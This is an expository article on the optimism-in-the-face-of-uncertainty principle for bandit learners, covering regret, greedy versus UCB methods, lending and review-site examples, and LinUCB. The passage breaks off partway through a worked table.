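# Optimism in the face of uncertainty in systems that learn from people

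## What does the principle say, and what is it for?

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for making repeated decisions with incomplete knowledge. A system that follows it considers every description of its surroundings that fits its observations so far, picks the one that would allow the best results, and acts as if that one were true. The rule addresses a conflict that arises whenever a system learns only from the results of its own actions. The choice that looks best on current evidence may provide no new information, while a more informative choice may turn out to be poor. Statisticians and control engineers worked out the rule in the 1980s, and computer scientists have since used it to build some of the standard algorithms for placing advertisements, laying out web pages and searching for moves in games.

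### A service and its readers

For example, a service might recommend articles to readers who arrive one at a time. It shows each reader local news, sport or science, then records whether they respond, say by opening the article. It gets no data on how that reader would have responded to something else. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a news website like this as a running example.

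The service is the learner, the system that repeatedly chooses, sees a response and adjusts. Each kind of article is an option, and each reader's visit is a round. The technical literature calls an option an arm, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A bandit problem is any repeated choice in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose. The reward is the number the learner tries to maximize, here 1 if the reader responds and 0 if not. A policy is a rule that determines what to do after every possible history of choices and responses. "Show everyone local news" is a policy, and so is "change to another kind after five readers in a row ignore this one".

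In the basic version of the problem, Slivkins assumes that readers come independently from one fixed population. Each kind of article then has a response rate that never changes and that the learner does not know. Write μ(a) for the rate of option a, μ⋆ for the highest of these rates, and aₜ for the option that the learner chooses in round t. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ⋆ − Σₜ μ(aₜ), with the sum running from t = 1 to T.

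Regret measures the reward that the learner loses by not choosing the best option from the start. Suppose the true response rates are 40 per cent for local news, 30 for sport and 50 for science. Showing science to 1,000 readers would bring 500 responses on average. Showing local news to 600 of them, sport to 100 and science to 300 would bring 240 + 30 + 150 = 420 on average, so the learner's regret is 80 responses. The same figure comes from multiplying the number of times the learner chose each inferior option by that option's shortfall and adding the results: 600 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20 = 80.

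The formula uses average rates, so it excludes chance variation in outcomes. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls this quantity the pseudo-regret. It distinguishes pseudo-regret from a comparison with whichever option did best on the actual sequence of rounds, where chance fluctuations alone can contribute an amount of order √T. People who design and compare policies use regret to measure performance, but the service cannot calculate its own regret in either sense because it does not know the true rates.

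Exploration is choosing an option in order to learn about it, and exploitation is choosing the one that looks best on present evidence. The two compete for the same readers. A learner could keep them apart, for instance by showing every kind of article to a fixed number of readers and then committing to the one with the best average, or by picking a kind at random for a small share of readers. Slivkins objects that both schemes schedule exploration without regard to the responses, so readers keep getting sport at the set rate however badly it has done. Optimism has no separate schedule. The learner repeats one calculation each round to choose what to show, and this also determines how much it explores.

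### One phrase, two rules

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the principle in three steps. The learner constructs the set of environments that are consistent with its data, identifies the most favourable environment in that set, and takes the decision that would be optimal there. In the article case, an environment, or model, is a list of three response rates. Almost any rate could by luck produce almost any run of responses, so the learner judges consistency at a fixed confidence level. It discards the values that its data contradict at that level, and the remaining values form the plausible set.

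People often shorten all this to "act as if your uncertain model is correct". The short version does not settle which model, and it fits two different rules. Under certainty equivalence, the learner computes its single best estimate and acts as if that estimate were the truth; computer scientists call such a learner greedy. Under optimism, it acts as if the most favourable member of the plausible set were the truth. A small invented record is enough to separate them:

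| Kind of article | Times shown | Responses | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 100 | 40 | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| Sport | 100 | 30 | 30% | 16% to 44% |
| Science | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0% to 73% |

The ranges come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent observations between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is within √(ln 40 / (2n)) of the observed average after n showings.

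The greedy learner shows the next reader local news, which has the highest estimate. The optimistic learner shows science, because in the most favourable plausible model 73 per cent of readers respond to it. Neither learner chooses sport, which has the same average as science but a narrower range after a hundred showings. A pessimistic learner, which acts as if the least favourable plausible model were true, would compare the lower ends of the ranges and choose local news.

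In a case this simple, optimism means picking the option with the highest upper end. That number is usually called the upper confidence bound (UCB), and it is the estimated value plus a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries the option more.

Certainty equivalence and optimism differ only in how they select a model. Write J(π, M) for the average reward that policy π would earn if model M were true. Certainty equivalence selects the M that fits the data best, while optimism selects, from the plausible set, the M whose best achievable reward is highest. Both then adopt the policy that maximizes J(π, M) for the selected M. Because the two rules share this last step, Campi, in *Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control*, could present an optimistic method as "still based on the certainty equivalence idea" while offering it as a cure for certainty equivalence's failures. Certainty equivalence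 can fail because a wrong estimate can lead to actions that never produce the evidence against it.

### A rule for acting, and what it costs to be wrong

An optimistic learner need not use the model it acts on to make predictions. The learner in the table should put the chance that the next reader will respond to science at 30 per cent, as the greedy learner would. It uses the 73 per cent figure only to choose what to show. In psychology, by contrast, optimism bias is an error of belief in which a person expects more than past experience warrants.

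The rule has the learner knowingly accept regret if it is wrong, for the chance of a lasting gain if it is right. Suppose the hope about science is mistaken and its true rate is 30 per cent, against 40 for local news. Showing science then loses a tenth of a response per reader on average. If the observed averages stay at the true rates and the confidence level stays at 95 per cent, the upper end of the range for science drops below 40 per cent after about 185 showings, 175 more than the ten already made. From then on local news always ranks higher, so the mistake loses at most 17 or 18 responses. Had the true rate for science been 50 per cent, showing it in place of local news would have gained ten responses for every hundred readers, for as long as the service ran.

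Campi gives the reasoning in a more general form, using costs instead of the rewards in the article case. A controller acts on the model that allows the lowest long-run cost among those its observations have not falsified. If the actual long-run cost differs from the model's prediction, the controller can rule that model out. If the cost matches, it is the lowest that any remaining model allows, so the controller is doing as well as it could if it knew the true system. Campi's theorem explicitly states the two conditions this argument needs. The observations must eventually falsify a model that predicts a lower cost than the controller incurs by acting on it, and the procedure must not rule out the true system.

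*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) presents a simple version of the principle, in which the learner starts with a finite list of deterministic candidate environments. The learner picks the candidate and policy that together predict the most reward, whether or not that candidate is likely. It follows the policy until an observation contradicts the candidate, then picks again from the candidates that remain. Each contradiction removes at least one candidate, so the contradictions must eventually stop, and from some point on the learner obtains the maximum reward.

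### Where the principle comes from

The idea has two origins. The older is adaptive control, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system whose parameters are unknown. *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains* (Kumar and Becker, 1982) described controllers whose long-run average cost equals the best achievable by someone who knew the system's transition probabilities. The controller selects the model that maximises the log-likelihood plus a bonus for models with larger achievable reward, rather than the likelihood alone. The weight on the bonus grows without limit, but more slowly than the number of observations.

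Mete, Singh and Kumar point out in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning* that this work came before both the definition of regret and the phrase "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Kumar has a stake in the claim, but the dates support it.

The statistical line begins with Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. They defined regret for the bandit problem and proved that it must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for any policy that performs well across all problems of the kind they studied. They also used upper confidence bounds to construct policies that reach this limit. In each round, their rule compares a leader, the option with the best average among those tried often enough, with a challenger, taken from the options in rotation. It chooses the challenger if the challenger's upper bound is at least as high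 as the leader's average, and otherwise chooses the leader. Later accounts tend to describe a slightly different rule, which chooses the option with the highest bound. In 1987 Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, proposed a class of simpler rules that also use upper confidence bounds.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the principle the form most students now learn. Their algorithm, UCB1, chooses the option with the highest bound. It adapts an index published by Agrawal in 1995 that needs only the total reward from each option and the number of tries. Earlier guarantees held in the limit of infinitely many rounds, but Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 stays within a logarithmic bound after any number of rounds, with no prior knowledge of the rewards except that they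 lie between 0 and 1. Many variants followed, and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that the proofs for several of the best known follow the same short outline.

Control engineers used their own vocabulary. Campi's 1997 method is called "bet on the best", and Bittanti and Campi (2006) later presented it as a general principle in *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems*. They described certainty equivalence as the fundamental paradigm of their field for three decades, but strictly suboptimal for general objectives. They named two remedies: biasing the estimate towards models with low cost, which is optimism, and injecting probing signals, which is exploration for its own sake.

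The reward bonus and the plausible set differ in how optimistic they are. *The Reward Biased Method*, by Mete, Singh and Kumar, compares them on the control of a linear system. The plausible-set method picks the most favourable model, at the edge of the set, while the bonus usually picks one well inside the set and nearer to the truth. The bonus method also had lower regret in their simulations. The comparison comes from proponents of the bonus method, but it suggests that how optimistic to be is a separate decision from whether to be optimistic.

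### When the environment is people

Lai and Robbins thought slot machines a frivolous illustration and named clinical trials as a "more worthy setting", with treatments of unknown efficacy and a long sequence of patients. In clinical trials, as in the article case, each round involves a person, who bears any regret. Slivkins lists a health outcome as the reward in a medical trial and the number of clicks as the reward for a service choosing articles. A click is a proxy, a measured signal that stands in for what people value, and the learner has to infer the rest of what they value from their behaviour.

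People also react to what a learner does. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that regret becomes ambiguous when the environment responds to the learner's past choices. The formula compares the learner's reward with that of showing science to everyone, but readers who had seen only science might have responded differently from the readers the learner actually served. People can also leave. In the basic model, a departure doesn't reduce future reward because the next arrival comes from the same population, but a reader who visits every morning may stop coming because of what the service showed. Readers can also answer questions, such as which kinds of article are worth the time. The basic bandit problem doesn't include such answers, since all its information comes from responses to what the learner has just shown.

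## Why is acting on the best estimate not enough?

A greedy learner can settle on an inferior option for good because of one unlucky result. Suppose option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.5, and the learner tries each once, then always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, A fails and B succeeds, so A's average is 0, B's is 1, and the learner picks B. B's average then drifts down towards 0.5 but never reaches 0, because B has already succeeded once. The learner therefore never tries A again, and A's average stays at 0.

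Each round spent on B loses a tenth of a success on average, so the expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round for ever, or 200 successes over 10,000 rounds. The actual figure is higher because other beginnings can also leave the learner with B. If both options fail at first, the next one to succeed keeps a positive average while the other stays at 0. A learner that breaks ties at random then ends up with B in 5 cases out of 11, which adds about 0.009 to the expected regret per round. The regret of Lai and Robbins's policies grows only logarithmically, so their loss per round shrinks towards zero.

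A longer trial period may not stop the learner from abandoning the better option. The chance that A fails ten times in a row is only 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, but the learner can abandon A even if some of those tries succeed. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) consider a greedy learner that starts with N₀ tries of each of two options. They prove that its chance of never choosing the better option again is at least of order 1/√N₀, as long as the gap between the two success rates is smaller than about 1/√N₀. Four times as many initial tries only halve that bound. The proof requires only that the better option's average over the trial falls a little below the worse option's true rate, and that the worse option's average never drops that low afterwards. Neither event is very unlikely.

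A trial usually identifies the better option if it is long enough for the size of the gap between the two. For a gap of 0.1, the learner has to try each option hundreds of times, including the inferior one, and it doesn't know the gap in advance.

Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, trace the problem to Robbins, who described it in 1952 and proposed experiments on a fixed schedule. The name "incomplete learning" comes from a 1974 paper in which Rothschild showed that even the optimal policy can fail to find the best option if the learner values early rewards more than late ones. Such a learner can be right to stop searching early, because the benefit of a better option might come too late to justify the search.

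Keskin and Zeevi use the term more broadly, for any learner whose estimates converge to a wrong value. Their examples include a seller who does not know how strongly demand responds to price and a physician who does not know how strongly patients respond to a dose. They prove that under certainty equivalence the estimate can, with positive probability, reach a wrong value that further observations do not correct.

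### Why the errors run one way

A greedy learner corrects early estimates that are too high by trying those options, but estimates that are too low can go uncorrected indefinitely. Suppose the service that recommends articles has correctly estimated that 40 per cent of readers respond to local news. If it overestimates the rate for science at 50 per cent, it shows science, gets fewer responses than predicted and switches back to local news. If it underestimates the rate for science at 30 per cent, it keeps showing local news and collects no data on science that could correct the error.

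Kumar and Becker turned this asymmetry into an inequality in 1982. Their argument also covers problems in which an action changes the situation the learner faces next. As before, J(π, M) is the average reward of policy π in model M. Write J⋆(M) for the best average reward that any policy can achieve in M, and M⋆ for the true model. Suppose a learner uses certainty equivalence, with the model that makes its observations most likely as its estimate, and the estimates settle on a model M̂, whose best policy is π̂. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, and Mete and colleagues both set out the reasoning, which has four steps:

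1. M̂ correctly predicts what happens under π̂. The learner keeps collecting data under that policy, so a model that was wrong about those data would fit worse and worse until the learner dropped it.
2. M̂ and M⋆ therefore agree on the average reward of π̂, which gives J(π̂, M̂) = J(π̂, M⋆).
3. Since π̂ is the best policy in M̂, J⋆(M̂) = J(π̂, M̂).
4. Since π̂ may not be the best policy in the true system, J(π̂, M⋆) ≤ J⋆(M⋆).

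Together these give

J⋆(M̂) = J(π̂, M̂) = J(π̂, M⋆) ≤ J⋆(M⋆).

The best reward available in the estimated model can fall below the true optimum but cannot exceed it. In the example with A and B, the learner settles on a model in which A succeeds with probability 0 and B with probability 0.5. The best reward in that model is 0.5, which is what the learner receives, but the true optimum is 0.6. The learner's predictions keep matching its results, so comparing the two would not reveal the problem.

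The inequality applies only to the model on which the estimates settle, and that model can be wrong. Two models can agree about B and disagree about A, and a learner that only ever chooses B cannot tell them apart. If any two candidate models gave different predictions for every action, the learner would identify the true model whatever it did, but Mete and colleagues point out that bandit problems do not meet this condition.

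The remaining errors all lie in one direction, so a bias in the other direction can correct them. Kumar and Becker's reward bonus, here written α(t)·J⋆(M), supplies that bias. Its weight α(t) grows slowly but without limit. Hung and colleagues explain that slow growth lets the learner still predict correctly under its own policy, so the inequality J⋆(M̂) ≤ J⋆(M⋆) continues to hold. Growth without limit gives the opposite inequality, J⋆(M̂) ≥ J⋆(M⋆). The two values must then be equal, which makes the learner's policy optimal in the true system.

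In the example with A and B, suppose the learner has only two candidate models, the true one and one in which A always fails, and both give B a success rate of 0.5. The learner's single try of A failed, which has probability 0.4 in the true model and 1 in the false one, so the false model leads by ln(1/0.4) ≈ 0.92 in log-likelihood. Further tries of B do not change that lead, because the two models agree about B. The true model has the higher best reward, 0.6 against 0.5, so its bonus is larger by 0.1·α(t), and it overtakes the false model once α(t) exceeds about 9.2. With α(t) = √t, this happens at about round 84, and the learner then tries A again.

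Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain why the same reasoning works for any finite list of models in the linear systems they study. A false model can fit the data better than the true one by only a finite amount, so a bonus that keeps growing must eventually outweigh that advantage. With infinitely many models there may be no largest advantage, which is why the infinite case had remained unsolved. They solved it for linear systems by using a bonus that grows more slowly than the logarithm of time.

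### Lending to people the model rejects

Lending has the same problem. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. If its model wrongly rejects a certain kind of applicant, the bank never gets the data that would show they repay. Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues call such rejections self-fulfilling in *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (2021). By contrast, wrongly accepted applicants default, and the model learns from the defaults.

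Other decisions about people also determine which outcomes can be observed. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of bail and parole. Courts can observe whether the people they release go on to offend, but not whether the people they keep in custody would have.

Pacchiano and colleagues propose an optimistic remedy, called PLOT, for lenders whose model is a neural network. A plausible set is hard to compute for such a model, so the lender instead checks, in effect, whether a model favourable to the applicant is still compatible with the evidence. Before deciding on an applicant, the lender adds that applicant to the training data as if the loan had already been repaid, retrains the model, and makes the loan if the retrained model predicts repayment. The invented repayment can change the prediction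 when the lender has seen few similar applicants, but when many have defaulted, their records outweigh it and the lender refuses the loan.

On three benchmark problems, PLOT matched or outperformed a greedy model, a model with random exploration and a neural version of the upper confidence bound method. Among applicants the current model would reject, PLOT was three to five times as likely to accept those who deserved a loan as those who did not. But this is a simple setting in which the lender gains one unit from a repaid loan, loses one unit from a default and learns the outcome immediately. In practice, a default can cost a lender far more than a missed customer, and it may take years to occur.

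Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, model a lender that approves applicants whose scores are above a threshold. The lender sets the threshold from its estimates of how scores are distributed among people who repay and people who default. If it never explores by approving applicants below the threshold, it learns only whether high scorers repay. They prove that its estimates of both distributions then stay too high, and they find that this can leave the threshold too high as well. Approving some applicants at random from the whole range below the threshold would correct the estimates, but the lender would also be lending to people who are very unlikely to repay.

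Their bounded version adds a lower limit. The lender approves everyone above the threshold, approves applicants between the limit and the threshold with a small probability, and rejects everyone below the limit. It sets the limit so that it expects half of the defaulters between the limit and the threshold to score below its current estimate of a typical defaulter's score. For example, if the threshold is 650, the estimate is 600 and the estimated distribution is symmetric around 600, the limit is 550. If the true typical score is 570, more than half of the defaulters in that range turn out to score below 600, and the lender lowers its estimate.

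Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the truth if each distribution has a single peak and the lender knows its shape apart from one number. The lender never tests applicants below the limit, so its conclusions about them depend on the assumed shape. Unlike optimism, the method explores at random within a band, regardless of which applicants might plausibly turn out well.

They also consider cheaper experiments, such as a very small loan or a credit card with a low limit. These give a noisier signal, because someone may repay a small loan and still default on a large one. In their analysis, these experiments correct the estimates more slowly than full loans but can cost less overall.

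### People who learn from each other's choices

The same trap can arise without a central learner. Customers on a review site read earlier reviews, choose the product that looks best to them and add a review. Each choice is sensible for that one purchase, but nobody has a reason to try a doubtful product for the benefit of later customers. Banihashem and colleagues model this as a bandit problem in which a new person chooses in every round. There are two products, everyone has the same tastes, and each person sees all earlier choices and results.

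In the model, a person may give a product with n reviews any value within √(η/n) of its average, where η sets the width of the interval. Someone who uses the average behaves like a greedy learner. An optimist uses the top of the interval and a pessimist uses the bottom. The 95 per cent ranges in the earlier table of article responses correspond to an η of about 1.84.

The main result is that when the gap between the products is small, the crowd settles on the worse one with probability at least of order e^(−O(η)). The exponent is a constant times η, so wider intervals make failure exponentially less likely. But for any fixed η, even if everyone is an optimist, the chance of failure does not fall to zero as more people arrive, and the expected regret grows in proportion to their number. An optimistic learner therefore has to widen its intervals as the rounds go by, as the UCB rule does. Pessimism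 does not help. If there are enough initial reviews, people with any mixture of degrees of pessimism fail about as often as people who go by the averages.

A small share of optimists makes a large difference. Suppose a fraction q of people are optimists with width η, and the rest may use any values within their intervals, including pessimistic ones. The bound on regret then has two parts. The first grows with the number of people but shrinks exponentially in η, and it does not depend on q. The second is a one-off loss of order η/(qΔ), where Δ is the gap between the two products. If only one person in twenty is an optimist, the one-off loss is up to twenty times as large as if everyone were, but the first part is unchanged. This is because the optimists keep trying the better product until it has a solid record, and everyone else sees that record and then rarely chooses the worse product.

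This depends on customers seeing the same record and having the same tastes. Real sites usually show average scores and review counts, and a product that suits an enthusiast may not suit the next customer. Banihashem and colleagues note that optimism is a well-documented bias, so a small share of optimists is realistic, but they do not claim that most people are optimists.

### When the best estimate is enough

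Certainty equivalence works very well in some problems, especially with a little added noise. One is linear-quadratic control, in which the state of a system changes by a linear rule plus random disturbances, and the controller tries to minimize a sum of squared deviations and squared effort. Keeping an aircraft near a set altitude is this general type of problem. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) show in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that if the model's parameters are wrong by a small amount ε, acting as if they were exact increases this sum only by an amount proportional to ε². The best earlier guarantee, for a controller designed to allow for model errors, was an increase proportional to ε.

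A small amount of exploration is enough because the regret from estimation error grows with the square of that error. Suppose the controller adds random noise of variance σ² to its actions for T rounds. The noise adds about Tσ² to the regret. It also reduces the estimation error to about 1/(σ√T), so the remaining error adds about T × 1/(σ²T) = 1/σ². The total is smallest when σ² = 1/√T, which gives regret of order √T, nearly the best possible rate. The optimistic method that Mania and colleagues compare with this one achieves the same rate, but it requires repeatedly solving a hard optimization problem.

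The guarantee depends on the noise, since Campi and Kumar report that plain least-squares estimates can converge to a false model in such systems. The initial model must also be fairly accurate, because with moderate errors, acting on the best estimate may fail to keep the system stable when a more cautious controller would succeed. The method works because trying a slightly different action in a linear system provides information about all the others. The learner choosing between A and B lacks this advantage, because it can't learn anything about A by varying how it uses B.

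Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, give an exact criterion for when greedy learning succeeds if the list of possible models is finite. A decoy is a model in which an actually inferior option is the best one and earns exactly what it earns in reality. The greedy learner succeeds if and only if the list contains no decoy. For A and B, any model that puts B at 0.5 and A lower is a decoy. The model M̂ in Kumar and Becker's argument is also a decoy whenever the learner's policy is not optimal. But if the learner knew in advance that the two success rates add up to 1.1, there would be no decoy, because learning that B succeeds half the time would reveal that A succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

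Failure here means that, from some starting data, the learner has a positive chance, possibly an extremely small one, of being stuck for ever. The greedy rule succeeds where no decoy exists, but Slivkins and colleagues prove that any algorithm will succeed there if it stops using options it has confidently identified as inferior. They also find decoys for almost all instances of several standard types of bandit problem, including those with linear rewards.

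Differences between users can remove the decoys. Suppose the service knows some features of each reader, such as age and reading history, and predicts the response to each kind of article as a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown and differ between kinds of article. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study this setting under a condition they call covariate diversity. If X is the list of a reader's features, the condition requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every vector u,

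λ_min( E[ X Xᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀.

The indicator 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} selects the readers on one side of a dividing line, and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much those readers vary in the direction where they vary least. Under this condition, however the estimates divide readers between two kinds of article, the readers on each side vary enough to reveal all the weights. The service therefore keeps showing both kinds and learns about both without deliberately exploring.

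Bastani and colleagues prove that with two options the greedy learner's regret then grows at the best possible rate. With three or more, the greedy learner succeeds only with some probability, because it may estimate that one option is worse than some other option for every reader and stop using it. The condition also fails if each kind of article has an unknown baseline appeal that is the same for all readers. The estimates could then rank one kind below the other for everybody, and the greedy learner would again stop showing it.

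Even small random differences between users can be enough for a greedy learner to do well. Kannan and colleagues let an adversary choose the features in every round, then add random noise with standard deviation σ to them. If a single set of weights applies to all options, the greedy learner needs no initial data, and its regret over T rounds is at most of order √(Td)/σ², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. Halving σ quadruples this bound. If each option has its own weights, the learner also needs some initial observations of every option. It needs more of them as the noise shrinks, but the number doesn't depend on T. With too few, the learner has, in some simple cases, a constant chance of regret that grows in proportion to T.

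Practical evidence favours greedy learning more than the long list of decoys might suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400. This is compatible with the theory, because the traps it describes may be rare in practice, while exploration gives up some expected immediate reward on every dataset.

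Even with varied users, the learner needs a model that lets it generalize from the options and people it has observed to those it has not. Slivkins and colleagues show this by replacing the weighted sum with a much weaker assumption, that similar users respond similarly to similar options. Decoys are then common again despite the varied users, because the learner can infer little about distant regions from results in one region.

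A service may not know in advance whether it will learn enough by being greedy, that is, by always acting on its current best estimates. Bastani and colleagues offer a compromise called Greedy-First, which starts out greedy and uses a statistical test to check whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should. If they are not, it switches to an algorithm that explores. The test fails when some option has not had a varied enough set of users, so the service can see which option lacks evidence and decide whether to assign it some users at random or drop it.

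## How does an optimistic learner keep its regret small?

An optimistic learner stops choosing an inferior option once it has enough evidence against it, and it needs less evidence to reject a worse option. The learner's expected regret then grows only as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The UCB1 algorithm of Auer and colleagues is an example that can be understood with very little mathematics.

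### Building the index

In UCB1, an option's upper confidence bound is called its index, and the size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If an option's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and have true mean μ, then after n tries

P(average ≤ μ − a) ≤ e^(−2na²).

The learner needs a margin a wide enough that the average plus a almost never falls below μ. Auer and colleagues use a = √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and ln is the natural logarithm. The right-hand side is then e^(−4 ln t), or 1/t⁴, which at round 100 is one in 100 million. This gives

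index = average + √(2 ln t / n).

The learner tries every option once, and from then on it always chooses the option with the highest index.

The chance of error is set as low as one in 100 million because the learner uses earlier results to decide when to try an option, so n is not fixed in advance. For example, a learner that drops an option after a bad run tends to stop at an unrepresentative moment. Slivkins deals with this by imagining a tape for each option that already holds all its future results, so that the learner's tenth try reads the tenth cell. The margin then has to be wide enough at every position where the learner might have stopped. At round t there are fewer than t² combinations of positions for two options, and each has a chance of at most 2/t⁴ of misleading the learner. The total for the round is below 2/t², and the sum over any number of rounds is at most π²/3, or about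 3.3.

Quadrupling the number of times an option has been tried halves its bonus. The bonus grows while the learner leaves the option alone, but very slowly, rising by a factor of √2 between round 100 and round 10,000. Because this growth has no limit, the learner always returns eventually to an option that began badly, whereas the optimists in the review-site model might not.

Suppose that after 100 rounds a learner has tried option A 90 times with an average of 0.60 and option B 10 times with an average of 0.40. Since 2 ln 100 is about 9.21, the indices are

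A: 0.60 + √(9.21/90) = 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92

B: 0.40 + √(9.21/10) = 0.40 + 0.96 = 1.36.

The learner tries B. No reward can exceed 1, so B's true average can't be 1.36, but this does no harm because the learner uses the indices only to rank the options. If B's average stays at 0.40, the learner tries it 25 more times before A's index is higher again. If 0.60 and 0.40 are also the true rates, those 25 rounds produce an average of five fewer successes than 25 rounds of A would.

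After that, the learner tries B less and less often. If both averages stay the same, it will have tried B about 310 times by round 10,000 and only about 190 more times by round 100,000.

### Why it cannot choose a worse option often

Let A be the best option, with mean μ⋆, and let B be worse by a gap Δ. Assume for the moment that each option's average is within its bonus of the true mean. Slivkins calls this the clean event. If the learner chooses B in some round, four things follow:

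1. B's index is at least as high as A's, since the learner chose B.
2. A's index is at least μ⋆, since A's average is below μ⋆ by no more than A's bonus.
3. B's index is at most B's true mean plus twice B's bonus, since B's average is above its true mean by no more than one bonus.
4. Twice B's bonus is therefore at least Δ.

The last line says that √(2 ln t / n) ≥ Δ/2, which rearranges to

n ≤ 8 ln t / Δ².

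Once the learner has tried B more often than this, it cannot choose B again until t has grown. *Bandit theory part I* (2016) summarizes the argument: after that many tries, B's index is below μ⋆, while A's is still above it.

The clean event can fail, but these failures add at most about 3.3 to the expected number of tries of B. Auer and colleagues conclude that after T rounds this expected number is at most 8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3. Each try adds Δ to the expected regret, so B contributes at most about 8 ln T / Δ, plus a constant. With more than two options, the bound is the sum of these terms over all the inferior options.

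The greedy learner fails at step 2 because nothing keeps its estimate of A above μ⋆. For the optimistic learner, step 4 limits the regret in any round to twice the bonus of the chosen option. A choice can therefore cause large regret only if the learner has little data on that option, and choosing it shrinks its bonus.

Slivkins also analyses Successive Elimination, which achieves regret of the same order as UCB1 without optimism. The learner tries all the remaining options in turn and drops an option when the top of its interval falls below the bottom of another's. Both proofs rely on the fact that an option the learner has tried many times cannot be much worse than the best.

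### How close this is to the best possible

With true rates of 0.60 and 0.40 and 10,000 rounds, the bound allows about 1,850 tries of B, compared with 310 in the earlier calculation. The bound is so loose because it covers the case where A looks as bad as its interval allows and B looks as good as its interval allows.

Lai and Robbins's lower bound shows how much a better algorithm could save. It applies to every policy whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on all problems of the given kind. For rewards of 0 or 1, as Ganesh (2019) sets out in *Multi-armed Bandits*, the expected number of tries of an option with mean p, when the best has mean q, must eventually be at least

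ln T / kl(p, q), where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The quantity kl(p, q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average try gives that the option's rate is p and not q. For 0.40 and 0.60 it is 0.081, so over 10,000 rounds the learner must try B about 114 times, losing about 23 successes. These figures are only a guide, because the bound is exact only as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

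A variant called KL-UCB reaches the limit by using this divergence in place of Hoeffding's inequality. Its index is essentially the largest value q for which n·kl(average, q) ≤ ln t. In the example at round 100, the index is 0.75 for A and 0.83 for B, so the learner still tries B, but the gap between the two is much smaller than before.

The bound of 8 ln T / Δ becomes useless when the gap Δ is tiny, but choosing the worse option then loses little. If B is worse by 0.01, choosing it in all 10,000 rounds loses only 100 successes. Regret is largest when the gap is just small enough to be difficult to detect within T rounds. Slivkins shows that UCB1's worst-case regret with K options is of order √(KT ln T).

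No algorithm can do much better, because for any algorithm and any T, there is some problem on which the expected regret is at least of order √(KT). The proof uses K options that all succeed half the time, except for one that succeeds more often by an amount of order √(K/T). Finding that option takes about as many tries as there are rounds. Slivkins's guarantee for exploring on a schedule that ignores the results is of order T^(2/3), leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of options. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

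### When people differ in known ways

UCB1 estimates a single response rate for each kind of article across all readers. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to readers with known features, using the weighted-sum model described earlier. If x is a reader's list of d features and θ is the list of unknown weights for one kind of article, the expected response is xᵀθ.

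For each kind of article, the learner keeps a matrix A and a list b:

A = I + Σ x xᵀ, b = Σ r x, θ̂ = A⁻¹b.

The sums run over the readers who have seen that kind, r is 1 if the reader responded and 0 if not, and I is the identity matrix. The estimate θ̂ is a least-squares fit with a slight pull towards zero, known as ridge regression. The plausible set contains all the weights that satisfy

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂) ≤ α².

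This is an ellipsoid centred on θ̂, and α sets its size. It is narrow in directions where the learner has seen many readers and long where it has seen few. The most favourable point in it for reader x gives a predicted response of

xᵀθ̂ + α √(xᵀA⁻¹x).

LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, shows the reader the kind of article with the highest estimated payoff plus bonus. If every reader has the single feature 1, the bonus is α/√(n + 1), where n is the number of times the learner has tried that kind of article. This bonus shrinks with more tries, as in UCB1, but unlike UCB1's it does not grow with time.

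Suppose x holds two scores, for interest in technology and in politics. The service has shown science articles to 24 readers with scores (1, 0), of whom 15 responded, and to nobody interested in politics. It has shown local news to 24 readers of each kind, and 10 in each group responded. With α = 1, the indices are:

| Reader's scores | Science: estimate + bonus | Local news: estimate + bonus |
|---|---|---|
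| (1, 0) | 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |
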